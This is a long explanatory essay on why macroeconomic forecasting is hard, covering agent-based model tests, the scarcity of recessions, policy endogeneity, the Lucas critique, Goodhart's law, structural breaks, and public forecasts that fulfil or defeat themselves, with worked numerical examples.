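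Poledna and colleagues forecast Austria's economy with a model that simulates every resident, about 4.7 million of them economically active and 4.1 million inactive, as well as firms in 62 industries, a government and a bank. Most of its numbers come directly from official statistics. In each simulated quarter, everyone predicts growth and inflation from their past values. Firms decide how much to produce, hire workers and buy materials. Shoppers then visit firms at random, but are more likely to visit those that are large or have low prices. If a firm goes bankrupt, its workers and suppliers lose income, and the bank may lend less to others because of its losses. Each forecast is the average of 500 simulations with different random shocks.

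The researchers started the model in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019 and compared its forecasts with those of other models. The table shows the typical errors (root mean squared) in forecasts of the level of Austrian output, calculated from their results.

| Model | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 1.8% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Vector model with long-run relationships between variables | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
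| Rule based only on last quarter's growth | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| DSGE | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Agent-based | 1.3% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The agent-based model had much smaller errors than the vector autoregression, but it was only about as accurate as the DSGE model and a simple rule that can be applied in a spreadsheet. Another purely statistical model had the smallest errors. Matching the standard tools was still an achievement, because no agent-based model had done so before, and this one can also forecast individual industries.

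The test favoured the agent-based model in one respect, because Poledna and colleagues used revised data that forecasters would not have had at the time. Austria's tables of trade between industries, for example, appear four or five years late. The test period also falls between the financial crisis and the pandemic, so the results show little about forecasting a severe recession.

Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, replicated the Austrian model and adapted it to Italy. They too found that it was about as accurate as basic statistical models. Varying the number of agents, from one for every 100,000 real people and firms to full scale for Austria, made no difference to accuracy. One reason they give is that the agents differ too little. All of them form expectations in the same way, so simulating millions of them adds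 little information. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, added housing markets and more varied households to the Austrian model and fitted it to all 38 OECD countries.

### A dozen recessions

The agent-based model's error two years ahead was 46% smaller than the vector autoregression's. But the difference was not statistically significant by the researchers' own test, so a gap that large could easily have arisen by chance. Two-year forecasts that start in neighbouring quarters cover mostly the same events, and a decade contains only five separate two-year periods.

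Recessions are rarer still. *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private organisation that dates American recessions, lists 13 that began in 1945 or later, 12 of them after the Second World War ended. The last was over by April 2020, and output was growing at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026).

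With so few recessions to study, economists can easily find warning signs that only appear to work. An indicator that has a 50% chance of flashing before any given recession, purely at random, has a 1 in 4,096 chance of flashing before all 12. Economists have many thousands of series to search, so they should expect to find a few with a perfect record and no predictive value. Checking for false alarms removes some of these, but the more series and combinations economists try, the more survive by luck.

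Forecasters could get more data by going further back, since the NBER's list of recessions starts in the 1850s. But recessions lasted 21.6 months on average before 1919 and only 10.3 months after 1945, so the older ones may be a poor guide to a modern economy. Forecasters could also include more countries, but the crisis of 2008 and the pandemic hit most of them together. As with the slightly correlated spenders, 38 countries that share their worst shocks provide much less information than 38 independent ones.

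### Policy that responds to the economy

Even with plenty of data, economists would struggle to measure the effects of policy, because policy isn't assigned at random the way treatment is in a good experiment. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that the Federal Reserve employs hundreds of economists so that it can set interest rates in response to the state of the economy.

A simple example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that each one-point cut in interest rates raises output by 1%, and that the central bank cuts rates by two points whenever it sees a shock that would otherwise lower output by 4%. Output then falls by 2%. When an equally large favourable shock arrives, the bank raises rates by two points and output rises by 2%. In the data, each one-point cut goes with a 1% fall in output. An economist who took this correlation for the effect of policy would conclude that a one-point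 cut lowers output by 1%, when it actually raises output by that amount. If the bank moved rates by four points in response to each shock instead, output would stay constant and interest rates would appear to have no effect.

Nakamura and Steinsson give 2008 as a real example. The Fed cut rates sharply while output was falling, because house prices had collapsed and banks were in trouble. Someone who naively compared interest rates with output would conclude that the cuts caused the recession.

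Economists therefore look for changes in policy that had some other cause. Nakamura and Steinsson measured how interest rates moved in the 30 minutes around Fed announcements, when hardly any other news could explain the change. This works well for measuring effects on financial markets. But these surprise changes are small, and by the time they could affect output several quarters later, many larger shocks have also hit the economy.

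Large policy changes are easier to see, but they seldom happen in isolation. When Nakamura and Steinsson asked prominent macroeconomists for the best evidence that monetary policy has real effects, one of the most common answers was the Fed's campaign against inflation under Paul Volcker. Output fell when the Fed raised rates in 1980, recovered when it lowered them, and fell again when it raised them to nearly 20%. But oil prices also jumped in 1979 and 1981, and the government restricted credit for several months in 1980.

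Researchers who study government spending face the same choice. Wars are useful for estimating its effects because governments do not start them in response to recessions. Robert Barro and Charles Redlick used American defence spending to estimate the multiplier, the rise in output for each extra dollar the government spends, and got 0.6 to 0.7. Almost all the information came from the two world wars and the Korean War, when rationing and patriotism also affected output. Data from only the years after the Korean War gave a range of uncertainty that included every remotely plausible value.

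### From California to the whole country

Regional data provide more cases than national data. When the United States builds up its armed forces, military spending rises much more in California than in Illinois, because California has more military equipment factories. Nakamura and Steinsson compared states during such buildups and found that each extra dollar of spending in a state raised its output by about $1.50 relative to other states. Most other regional estimates are between $1.50 and $2.00, while most of the more credible national estimates are between 50 cents and $1.00.

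These figures can all be correct, because they measure different things. The regional method uses only differences between states in the same year, so it leaves out anything that affects all states equally, such as the Fed's interest rates and the federal taxes that pay for the spending.

Imagine a country with two states of equal size. The government spends an extra $10 billion in California, which raises output there by $15 billion before anyone else reacts. The central bank then raises interest rates and the government raises taxes, which together lower output by $5 billion in each state.

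| | California | Illinois | Difference | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank and taxes do not react | +$15 billion | 0 | $15 billion | +$15 billion |
| Central bank and taxes react | +$10 billion | −$5 billion | $15 billion | +$5 billion |

The difference between the states is $15 billion whether or not anyone reacts, so the regional multiplier is 1.5 in both cases. The national multiplier is 1.5 if nobody reacts and 0.5 if they do. Comparing groups removes the common shocks that make national data hard to interpret, but also the common reactions that a national forecast has to include.

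Regional estimates can still show which models are wrong. Nakamura and Steinsson simulated the same military buildups in several models with more than one region. The textbook versions gave a regional multiplier below 1, which is too low to match the data. A model that came closer implied that output responds strongly to demand, and that the national multiplier can be large when the central bank does not raise interest rates.

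To forecast the effect of the next spending programme, an economist would have to choose such a model and predict how the central bank will respond. The effect also depends on how much spare capacity the economy has, how long people think the programme will last, and whether it surprises them. Households and firms that now expect such programmes may not react as they did to earlier ones.

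## How changing expectations break estimated relationships

To forecast how households and firms will react to a policy, economists need to know what those households and firms expect. Nobody can observe most expectations directly, so macroeconomic models include a rule for how people form them. Economists have mainly used two such rules.

### Adaptive expectations

With adaptive expectations, people correct their last forecast by part of its error. If πᵉₜ is the inflation people expected in year t and πₜ is the inflation they got, they expect

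πᵉₜ₊₁ = πᵉₜ + λ(πₜ − πᵉₜ)

for the following year, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Phillip Cagan used a rule of this kind in 1956 to study hyperinflation. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, credits the standard form to Marc Nerlove, who used it to study farm prices.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and people have long expected inflation of 2%. Inflation then rises to 6% and stays there. People expect 4% after one year, 5% after two and 5.5% after three. Their forecasts get closer every year but are always too low. If inflation instead rose by one point every year, their forecasts would eventually be two points too low every year, and they would never notice the pattern.

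### Rational expectations

In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961), John Muth proposed that people's expectations are on average the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. In symbols,

πᵉₜ₊₁ = E[πₜ₊₁ | Iₜ],

where the right-hand side is the average outcome that the model implies, given the information I that people have in year t. People still make errors, but the errors average zero, and nothing people knew at the time could have predicted them.

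Muth's main example was a crop that farmers plant before they know its price. The strawberry market works this way if growers supply 20 + 10Pᵉ kilos, where Pᵉ is the price they expect at harvest. Demand is still 100 − 10P, so the harvest sells for P = 8 − Pᵉ. If last year's price was $5 and growers expect the same again, they grow 70 kilos and the price falls to $3. They then expect $3 and grow only 50 kilos, and the price returns to $5. This cycle, which economists call a cobweb, repeats forever, and growers are wrong every year. They would be right only if they expected $4.

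Muth argued that if economic theory predicted prices much better than firms did, someone could profit by running a firm or selling forecasts. That opportunity would disappear only when firms' expectations matched the theory. He did not claim that business people solve equations, agree with each other or foresee the future perfectly. As evidence, he cited research in which farmers' average forecasts were considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation, and noted that cycles in pig prices were longer than the cobweb theory implied.

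Muth showed that adaptive expectations are the best possible forecast when some shocks are permanent and others fade at once. The best λ, the share of last year's forecast error that people add to their next forecast, depends on the mix of shocks. If every change in inflation were permanent, people should set λ to 1. If inflation varied randomly around 2%, they should ignore last year's error and set λ to 0. So if a central bank starts to bring inflation back to 2% after every shock, people who keep the old λ will make needless errors. If people lower λ instead, an economist who assumes the old value will misjudge what they expect.

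### The rise and fall of the Phillips curve

In 1958 A. W. Phillips published a study showing that wages in Britain from 1861 to 1957 had usually risen faster when unemployment was low. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a curve showing a similar relationship for the United States, with price inflation in place of wage growth, and described it as a menu of choices between inflation and unemployment. Large forecasting models included the relationship, and their simulations implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

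Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps disputed this in the late 1960s, before the curve had visibly failed. They argued that inflation raises employment only when people don't expect it. A firm that sees the price of its product rise may think the product has become more valuable and hire more workers. Once everyone expects the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate.

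Between 1969 and 1975, American unemployment rose from 3.5% to 8.5% and inflation rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. If the Phillips curve had stayed where it was, inflation should have fallen when unemployment rose so much. Many economists concluded that Friedman and Phelps had been right. However, the price of oil also roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which could have raised both inflation and unemployment without any change in expectations.

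A simple model shows what Friedman and Phelps had in mind. Let y be output relative to normal, in percent, and suppose that

y = 0.5(π − πᵉ).

While people expect 2% inflation, an economist will find that y = 0.5π − 1 fits the data well, so 6% inflation seems to raise output by 2%. The government therefore raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there. Once people expect 6%, the relationship becomes y = 0.5π − 3, and the gain disappears.

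| What people expect | Relationship in the data | Output with 2% inflation | Output with 6% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% inflation | y = 0.5π − 1 | Normal | 2% above normal |
| 6% inflation | y = 0.5π − 3 | 2% below normal | Normal |

The economist estimated the coefficient of 0.5 correctly, but the constant contained the public's expectations, so it changed when they did. With adaptive expectations and a λ of 0.5, output would be 2% above normal in the first year, 1% in the second and 0.5% in the third. With rational expectations and a policy that everyone knew about and believed, output would not rise above normal even in the first year. If the government later returned to 2% inflation while people still expected 6%, output would fall to 2% below normal.

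### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), extended this argument from the Phillips curve to macroeconomic models in general. According to Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), the work of Friedman and Phelps was his motivation. The large models of the time took the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy and other outside influences, ε is chance, and θ is a list of fixed parameters. To compare two policies, economists put different values of x into the model and left F and θ alone. Lucas gave three reasons why this would not work:

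1. The equations in F describe decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest, and people make the best decisions they can in their situation.
2. The best decision depends on the future values of things such as income, prices and taxes, so people need a view of how these behave.
3. A change in policy changes how these things behave, so the best decisions change as well.

A change in policy will therefore change θ, and perhaps F. An economist who holds them fixed assumes that people don't update their beliefs when the facts change.

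Lucas used investment tax credits to show how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and a firm's cost of capital is 14%. If we ignore other taxes, using the machine for a year costs the firm $29, which is the $100 price plus $14 for capital, minus the $85 the machine is still worth. Now suppose the government pays 10% of the price of new machines. If the credit is permanent, the firm pays $90, but the machine will be worth only $76.50 in a year because buyers can get new ones for $90. The cost of using it falls by $2.90, to $26.10. If the credit lasts only one year, the firm pays $90 and the machine will still be worth $85 at the end of the year, so the cost falls by $11.40, to $17.60.

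A temporary credit is therefore almost four times as strong an incentive to invest this year. Lucas calculated the effect of a credit that typically lasts one year, after an average of five years without it. Introducing the credit would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as standard forecasts implied, because those forecasts treated every credit as permanent. He added that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

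In the case of the Phillips curve, Lucas thought that even the slope could change. In his model, a firm sees the price of its own product but not prices in general, so it has to guess how much of a price rise is just inflation. The slope is

β × τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where β is how strongly firms respond to a rise in their relative price, τ² is the variance of relative prices, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If β is 1 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 0.5, as in the example above. If erratic policy triples σ², the slope falls to 0.25, because firms learn to treat most price rises as inflation.

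Lucas praised the short-term forecasts of the large models and wrote that his argument was only occasionally important for them. He directed it at conditional forecasts of the effects of policy, the kind of forecasting that Wren-Lewis and Cochrane regard as more promising for economists.

Lucas also thought that economists could forecast the effects of some policies. If a government announces a rule and people understand it, economists can try to work out how people's best decisions depend on the rule. They cannot do this for a series of unexplained policy changes, because they do not know how people will interpret them.

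Lucas acknowledged that much of this was not new. He found the argument implicit in work by Friedman, Muth and Frank Knight, and credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen with anticipating many of his criticisms. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo had compared some economic relationships to the one between a car's throttle and its speed on a flat road. A driver can rely on that relationship without understanding the engine, but it may no longer hold if a mechanic changes the engine.

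The argument's logic is hard to fault, but it does not show how much θ will change. That depends on how much the future matters to the decision and on whether people notice the new policy. A driver deciding whether to cross the Throgs Neck Bridge today has little reason to care about next year's toll, so Stantec can use responses to old toll rises to forecast responses to new ones. A firm buying a machine, by contrast, has to think about taxes for years ahead.

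### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, made a similar observation in 1975. He originally wrote that a regularity in the data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, the paper that quotes him, describes the Lucas critique as a closely related idea and notes that people have since used Goodhart's law so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous.

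Goodhart's law describes a tendency for regularities to collapse, whereas Lucas specifically argued that they collapse because new policies change expectations and therefore decisions. Regularities can also collapse for other reasons. Suppose spending has always risen with bank deposits, so the central bank limits deposits to limit spending. Banks may then invent accounts that do not count as deposits, and spending may rise anyway.

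A regularity can disappear even when only the central bank changes its behaviour. If orders for machinery always drop before a recession, the central bank may start cutting interest rates whenever orders drop. If it does this well, output will stay steady, and machinery orders will no longer predict recessions.

A question-and-answer text from Lancaster University calls Goodhart's law somewhat more pessimistic than the Lucas critique. This seems right, because Lucas's explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to model how decisions depend on policy.

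### Looking for the predicted shifts

If the Lucas critique matters in practice, estimated relationships should change when policy does. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence each gave. They found virtually no evidence supporting the critique, and many studies that contradicted it for particular relationships.

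Many of these studies tested for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the process that generates the data and make old estimates misleading. If the equation for policy breaks at some date, the critique implies that equations for behaviour that depends on expected policy should break too. Farmer describes how Carlo Favero and David Hendry applied this test to Britain in 1992. They found a break in the process that determined the money supply, but the same equation fitted the public's demand for money throughout. They concluded that people did not have rational expectations.

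Farmer accepted the finding for the sake of argument but not the conclusion. He considered that people might use rules of thumb after a policy changes until they learn how the new one works. He preferred the explanation that, in some models, many sets of beliefs are consistent with rational expectations, so the relationships in the data need not change with policy in the way the test requires.

The test itself may also be weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied it to data from a simulated economy and found that it could not detect the critique's relevance in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, pointed out that standard tests assume the random errors in a relationship are equally large before and after a policy change. That assumption failed around 1980, when the Federal Reserve began to respond much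 more strongly to inflation and the American economy also became steadier, so the errors shrank.

Lubik and Surico simulated an economy in which such a policy change altered people's behaviour, and the standard tests usually failed to detect the change. When Lubik and Surico allowed for the change in the size of the errors, they found shifts in both the simulated data and actual American data. The simulation shows only that the tests could have missed real shifts, since they built the shifts into it. Their result for the actual data is better evidence that the critique matters, although it concerns a single change in policy.

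*Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how Keynesian economists used statistical investigations in the 1970s and 1980s to argue that the critique had little relevance to their everyday work. The Keynesians may have been right about small policy changes, which people often do not notice or do not expect to last. There is better evidence of important shifts in estimated relationships after large, well-known changes, such as the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation.

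### Forecasts from models built to survive the critique

DSGE models were partly a response to Lucas. Their parameters are supposed to describe preferences and technology, which a change in policy should not alter, and their households and firms usually have rational expectations. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, tested how well a leading such model could forecast the American economy. They re-estimated it for each Federal Reserve staff forecast from 1992 to 2004, using only data available at the time, and compared its forecasts with those from the staff and from a vector autoregression.

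The DSGE model's errors were similar to the other two's and often smaller, but none of the three was much use beyond the current quarter. The table shows how much of the variation in inflation and growth the forecasts accounted for, after correcting for any consistent bias.

| Forecast | Inflation, current quarter | Inflation, three quarters later | Growth, current quarter | Growth, three quarters later |
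|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 13% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Vector autoregression | 17% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| Federal Reserve staff | 48% | 2% | 13% | 0% |

Guessing the average for the whole period every time would have done about as well, although no forecaster could have known that average in advance.

This disappointing record does not show that the DSGE model is wrong. Edge and Gürkaynak point out that inflation should be hard to forecast when the central bank is good at controlling it. If the bank offsets every change it can foresee, the remaining changes are the ones it couldn't foresee. Federal Reserve staff had forecast inflation very well in an earlier period, when it swung widely, but from 1992 to 2006 it mostly varied at random around a steady average, so even a correct model would have failed to predict it.

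The results also do not show that the model survives the Lucas critique. To test this, economists would need to compare its conditional forecasts with the effects of a new policy, and they rarely get a clear opportunity.

### Breaks that policy did not cause

Relationships can also break when policy stays the same. Lucas noted that new technology can shift parameters. Hendry and Michael Clements have argued that structural breaks, whatever their cause, are the main reason for serious forecasting failures. They consider shifts in a variable's average level the most damaging.

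Suppose that economic growth has averaged 3% a year, and that a forecaster has correctly estimated

growth = 1.5 + 0.5 × last year's growth.

Productivity then slows permanently, average growth falls to 1%, and the 1.5 in the equation becomes 0.5. Once growth has settled at 1%, the old equation gives a forecast of 2% for the next year and 2.9% for five years ahead, so the forecaster keeps predicting a recovery that doesn't happen. By contrast, if the equation had changed to 2.4 + 0.2 × last year's growth, average growth would still be 3%. The old equation's forecasts would then sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, but right on average.

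A simple remedy is to subtract the latest error from the next forecast. In this example, the forecaster would subtract one point and correctly predict 1%. Lucas reported that forecasters were already making similar adjustments in the 1970s, and that these made the actual forecasts from one well-known model better than those from its published equations. But adjusting for a one-off shock makes the next forecast worse. The adjustment also doesn't show why the average has changed, so it doesn't help predict the effect of a policy.

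The inflation of 2021 to 2023 shows how hard it can be to tell such causes apart. American consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022 but only 3.0% in the year to June 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4%. In the simple model above, inflation can fall from 6% to 2% without output falling below normal only if people still expect 2%. Consistent with this, Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard found in research published in 2025 that long-term expectations had remained fairly stable. But they attributed most of the initial rise in inflation to energy and food prices and to shortages of particular goods. As these pressures eased, inflation would have fallen to some extent whatever people expected.

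### Whether deep parameters stay fixed

Economists call the parameters that describe preferences and technology "deep" because they expect them to stay the same when policy changes. But preferences may change too. People who have lived through high inflation may become more cautious about saving in cash, and years of unemployment may change how people feel about work.

Some parameters in DSGE models are also less deep than they look. In the model Edge and Gürkaynak tested, each firm has a fixed probability of being able to reconsider its price in any quarter. Real firms have more reason to reconsider their prices when inflation is 20% than when it is 2%. An economist who estimated this probability when inflation was low could therefore be badly wrong about the effects of a policy that caused high inflation, which is the kind of error Lucas warned about.

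Noahpinion's *The Lucas Critique and Hard Money* (2012) similarly argues that macroeconomists treat some shocks in these models as unaffected by policy because of professional consensus rather than evidence, which leaves room for political bias. A later post on Uneasy Money argues that the critique applies to all models, including those based on individual choices, because such models are strictly valid only in equilibrium and cannot predict how an economy moves from one equilibrium to another.

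Treating a policy change as something that comes from outside the model is also a problem. People with rational expectations should realise that a government may change its policy, and allow for this before it happens. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites earlier work showing that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended for evaluating policy is vulnerable to Lucas's own argument for this kind of reason. Grossman proposed modelling how policymakers choose policies. This could improve forecasts, but it would require economists to predict the government's decisions as well as the public's.

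## When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

Governments, firms and households base some of their decisions on economists' forecasts, so publishing a growth forecast may change how fast the economy grows. Weather forecasters do not have this problem, because people's reactions to a forecast of rain do not affect whether it rains.

### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are impossible because people react to them. He wrote his critique at Harvard, where forecasters were looking for regular patterns in past business data. Walter Friedman, in *Fortune Tellers* (2014), quotes his claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

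Morgenstern compared forecasting to Sherlock Holmes's attempt to escape Professor Moriarty on a train to Dover. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go all the way to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in a real economy, where far more than two people are guessing what the others will do.

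In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, which he called the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his best-known example, a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail causes it to fail. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million, has $20 million in cash and has lent out $90 million, but could raise only $60 million by selling the loans quickly. If depositors ask for $15 million, the bank pays them from its cash. If they all believe the rumour and ask for all their money immediately, the bank can raise only $80 million and fails. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that it was true.

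Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends largely on whether people want to do what they think others will do. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers are often hermits. If a navigation app forecasts light traffic on a road, enough drivers may take that road to cause a jam.

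Both effects make it harder to test a theory. A false theory can appear to succeed if people make its predictions come true, and a correct one can appear to fail if, for example, a government reads its recession forecast and prevents the recession.

### Allowing for the reaction

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in a 1954 paper about prices, and Herbert Simon did so the same year in a paper about elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves, from public ones, which people can react to. All three asked whether a forecaster could allow for the reaction and publish a number that would still come true.

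Suppose households and firms expect the economy to grow by 2% next year, but forecasters know of a problem that will hold growth to 1%. If they publish a forecast of F and everyone believes it, people change their spending and investment, and growth becomes

1 + 0.5(F − 2).

| Published forecast | Growth | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | |
| 2% | 1% | 1 too high |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 too high |
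| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25 too high |
| 0% | 0% | None |

A forecast of 1% would have been right if the forecasters had kept it secret, but publishing it cuts growth to 0.5%. The only accurate public forecast is 0%, which economists call a fixed point because it equals the outcome it brings about. Publishing it leaves growth one point lower than publishing nothing. A forecast of 4% would raise growth to 2%, but people would soon stop believing forecasters who were regularly two points too high.

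Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a fixed point exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and responds to the forecast without jumps. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates the argument with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. The forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal. The curve showing how the outcome responds to the forecast starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

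Simon asked whether a published forecast can be right when it sways voters. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If some voters like to back a winner, a published forecast of F% might change the candidate's share to 54 + 0.2(F − 50). A forecast of 54% would then produce 54.8%, but a forecast of 55% would be exactly right. If voters sympathised with the underdog instead, the share might be 54 − 0.2(F − 50), and the correct forecast would be about 53.3%.

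Rational expectations are a similar fixed point, in people's beliefs rather than in a published forecast. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, describe Muth's work as building on the 1954 proofs. They find it ironic that Modigliani and Simon both took a negative view of rational expectations.

### What forecasters need to know about the reaction

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting society are already present when a forecast is kept private. But to find the fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after it is published, forecasters must also know how people will react to it, including how far they will believe it. Palacio-Vera objects that forecasters may never learn this, even if a correct forecast exists.

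In the strawberry market with a planting season, the harvest sells for P = 8 − Pᵉ, where Pᵉ is the price growers expect. If growers fully believe a published forecast, the correct forecast is $4. But if they would otherwise expect last year's price of $5, and they average that with the published forecast F, the price is 5.5 − 0.5F. A forecast of $4 then leads to a price of $3.50, and the correct forecast is about $3.67.

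Misjudging the reaction matters more when people react strongly. In the growth example, each percentage point added to the forecast adds half a point to growth. If it actually added 0.8 points, the correct forecast would be −3%. Forecasters who assumed half a point would publish 0%, and output would shrink by 0.6%.

Forecasters who can try repeatedly may be able to find the fixed point by trial and error. Computer scientists study this under the name performative prediction. For example, when a program predicts that a visitor will like a video, a video site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Engineers regularly retrain such programs on new data, some of which the programs' own predictions have influenced. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the predictions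 affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

The growth example works the same way. Forecasters who always publish the last result as their next forecast would go from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on towards 0%, because growth changes by half as much as the forecast does. If growth changed by more than the forecast did, their errors would increase with each attempt. In practice, forecasters of annual growth get only one result a year, and the economy changes between attempts.

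Palacio-Vera's own model is somewhat more encouraging, because people in it revise their expectations after making errors. If a significant proportion of people are hermits, behaviour settles at a level that forecasters can predict without knowing how much people believe them. If nearly everyone is a tracker, people's responses can make many different forecasts come true, and getting a forecast right depends mainly on whether people believe the forecaster.

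### When no single forecast is right

Suppose the government cuts taxes whenever forecasters predict growth below 0.5%, and the tax cut raises growth to 3%. If forecasters predict 0.5% or more, the government does nothing and growth is −1%. Every forecast below 0.5% is then too low, and every other forecast is too high.

The 1954 proofs do not cover this case because growth jumps when the forecast crosses 0.5%. A jump can rule out a correct forecast only when people or governments react against the forecast. If a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and the outcome has upper and lower limits, a correct forecast exists even when the outcome jumps. For example, bank depositors leave their money in if they expect nobody to withdraw, and rush to take it out if they expect everyone to, so either forecast can be correct.

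Critics of the 1954 proofs have argued that jumps are normal in social life. The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a letter to Times Higher Education that the theorem behind Simon's argument does not apply to discrete things such as choices. A voter picks one candidate or the other, so vote shares move in steps. Steven Durlauf, who had reviewed Barrow's book *Impossibility*, thought this objection missed the point.

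Barrow is right about the theorem, but in a large election the jumps in the vote share may be too small to matter. If a million voters each change their minds at a slightly different forecast, the vote share moves by one millionth at a time, and some forecast will be correct to within about one vote. A government that changes policy at a single threshold causes a much larger jump. Polakow and colleagues cite a more general objection by Richard Henshel, who argued in 1995 that smooth reactions are so unrealistic that the 1954 result rarely applies.

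Even if people react smoothly to a forecast, a correct one may not exist. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied public predictions in a general-equilibrium model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

The apple market described earlier, which is not Jordan's example, shows one way this can happen. There, a slightly larger rise in demand can make the price jump from near 1 pear to above 3. Suppose people plan to use more apples when they hear that apples will be cheap, so that a forecast of F raises demand by 0.2(4 − F). A forecast of 2 raises demand by 0.4, and the price goes to about 3.2. A forecast of 2.2 raises demand by 0.36, and the price goes to about 1.3. No forecast is correct, because the price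 jumps from above the forecast to below it, even though people respond gradually to the forecast.

If the government's reaction is uncertain, a published forecast can still be right on average. Suppose the probability of the tax cut falls steadily from 100% after a forecast of 0% to zero after a forecast of 1%. After a forecast of F percent, average growth in percent is 3(1 − F) − F, or 3 − 4F. This equals F when F is 0.6, so a forecast of 0.6% is right on average, although actual growth will be either 3% with the tax cut or −1% without it.

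### Choosing the forecast at random

If the government's reaction is entirely predictable, forecasters can add the uncertainty themselves by choosing at random which forecast to publish. In the fixed-threshold example, they could publish 0.499% with probability three-eighths and 0.5% with probability five-eighths. Growth would then average 0.5%, almost exactly matching the average forecast.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that if an outcome has upper and lower limits, forecasters can always find random forecasts that are calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. This holds however abruptly people react to the forecasts, and forecasters do not need to know the reaction in advance.

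The method starts with a long series of practice forecasts. Before each one, an algorithm weights its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts, and searches for a new forecast at which the weighted errors add up to zero. After many rounds, the forecaster picks one of the algorithm's past forecasting rules at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. A school system that makes predictions about thousands of pupils can collect that much data, but a country with one growth figure per year cannot, especially if people's reactions change over the decades.

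Morgenstern had eventually accepted randomness as an answer to his puzzle. In his 1944 book on game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, Moriarty goes to Dover and Holmes gets off early, each with a probability of 60%. Neither can then do better by changing his plan.

Perdomo also warns that calibrated forecasts can be useless. In the growth example, the random forecasts are always about 0.5%, while growth is always 3% or −1%. Readers can't tell from the forecast which it will be unless they know the government's rule. If they do, they can predict growth perfectly, because a forecast of 0.499% means the tax cut will happen. Perdomo's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it only covers tests that treat nearly identical forecasts alike.

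In his own example, an event's actual probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is more than 50%. No single forecast is right, but forecasters who choose at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number are almost perfectly calibrated. The event then happens about half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.25. If they forecast 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time, so the forecast would be wrong by one point, but its average squared error would be only 0.01.

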